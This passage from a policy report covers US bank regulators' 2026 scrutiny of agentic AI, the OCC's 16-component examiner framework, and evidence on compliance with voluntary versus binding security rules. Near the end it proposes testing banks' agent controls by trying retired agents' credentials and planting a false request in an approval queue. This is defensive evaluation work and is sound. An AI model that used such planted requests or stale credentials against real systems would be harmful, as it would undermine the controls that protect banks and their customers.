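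Bank examiners did not wait for new guidance before asking about AI. By June they were doing so during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an association of state regulators published questions and risk tiers for its members' examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators stepped up their efforts further in October.

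The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to ask the public about banks' use of agentic AI. On 4 November it issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excluded. Its 16 components range from an agent's permitted uses to the bank's ability to recover when the agent fails.

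Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test for agents than the AI Act's. The account-opening agent would probably rank high on the OCC's scale, but it may not be high-risk under the AI Act, because the Act's entry on credit checks covers individuals, not companies.

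But the framework only partly closes the gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. It gives examiners 16 topics to ask about but formally requires no particular answers. Most banks will probably prepare answers anyway, since few want to disappoint an examiner. How much the framework matters depends on what examiners can do about a bad answer. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Scrapping them could affect the security of AI agents more than adding questions to the framework would.

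### Whether organisations follow voluntary guidance

Direct evidence about agents is scarce. The closest evidence concerns AI model developers, who made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half the available marks. The average for protecting model weights, the commitment closest to ordinary security, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have protected their weights well but kept the details secret, so these scores are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

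Binding requirements do not guarantee compliance, and they may achieve little more than voluntary guidance if nobody checks them. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently applying the security controls their contracts required. The department had relied largely on contractors to assess themselves, and has since been introducing outside assessments for many of them.

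A fairer test compares organisations that must follow a set of instructions with organisations that are only advised to follow them. Since 2021 CISA has kept a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Federal civilian agencies must fix these flaws by set deadlines, while CISA only urges other organisations to do so. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found in 2024 that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. This supports binding rules, although the agencies also get help and monitoring from CISA that most companies lack.

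Laws requiring organizations to notify people of data breaches allow another comparison, because US states introduced them in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used these differences to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest, but notification laws cost little compared with most security regulation.

Bank examinations could provide similar evidence about agents. Supervisors examine banks on a schedule, so some banks will face questions about their agents a year before others, for reasons unrelated to how secure they are. Researchers could compare the two groups just before the second is examined. They should test controls directly, for example by trying the credentials of retired agents and planting a false request in an approval queue, because banks may overstate their own controls. Adding a group with binding requirements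 would show whether legal force has any effect beyond that of an examiner's questions.

Comparing incidents would take much longer. If binding rules cut the share of organisations with a serious incident each year from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. The total, about 4,600, is more than the number of banks in the United States. The comparison would also be misleading if only the group under binding rules had to report incidents, because that group would appear to have more of them. Both groups would need the same duty to report, even if every other requirement stayed voluntary for one of them.
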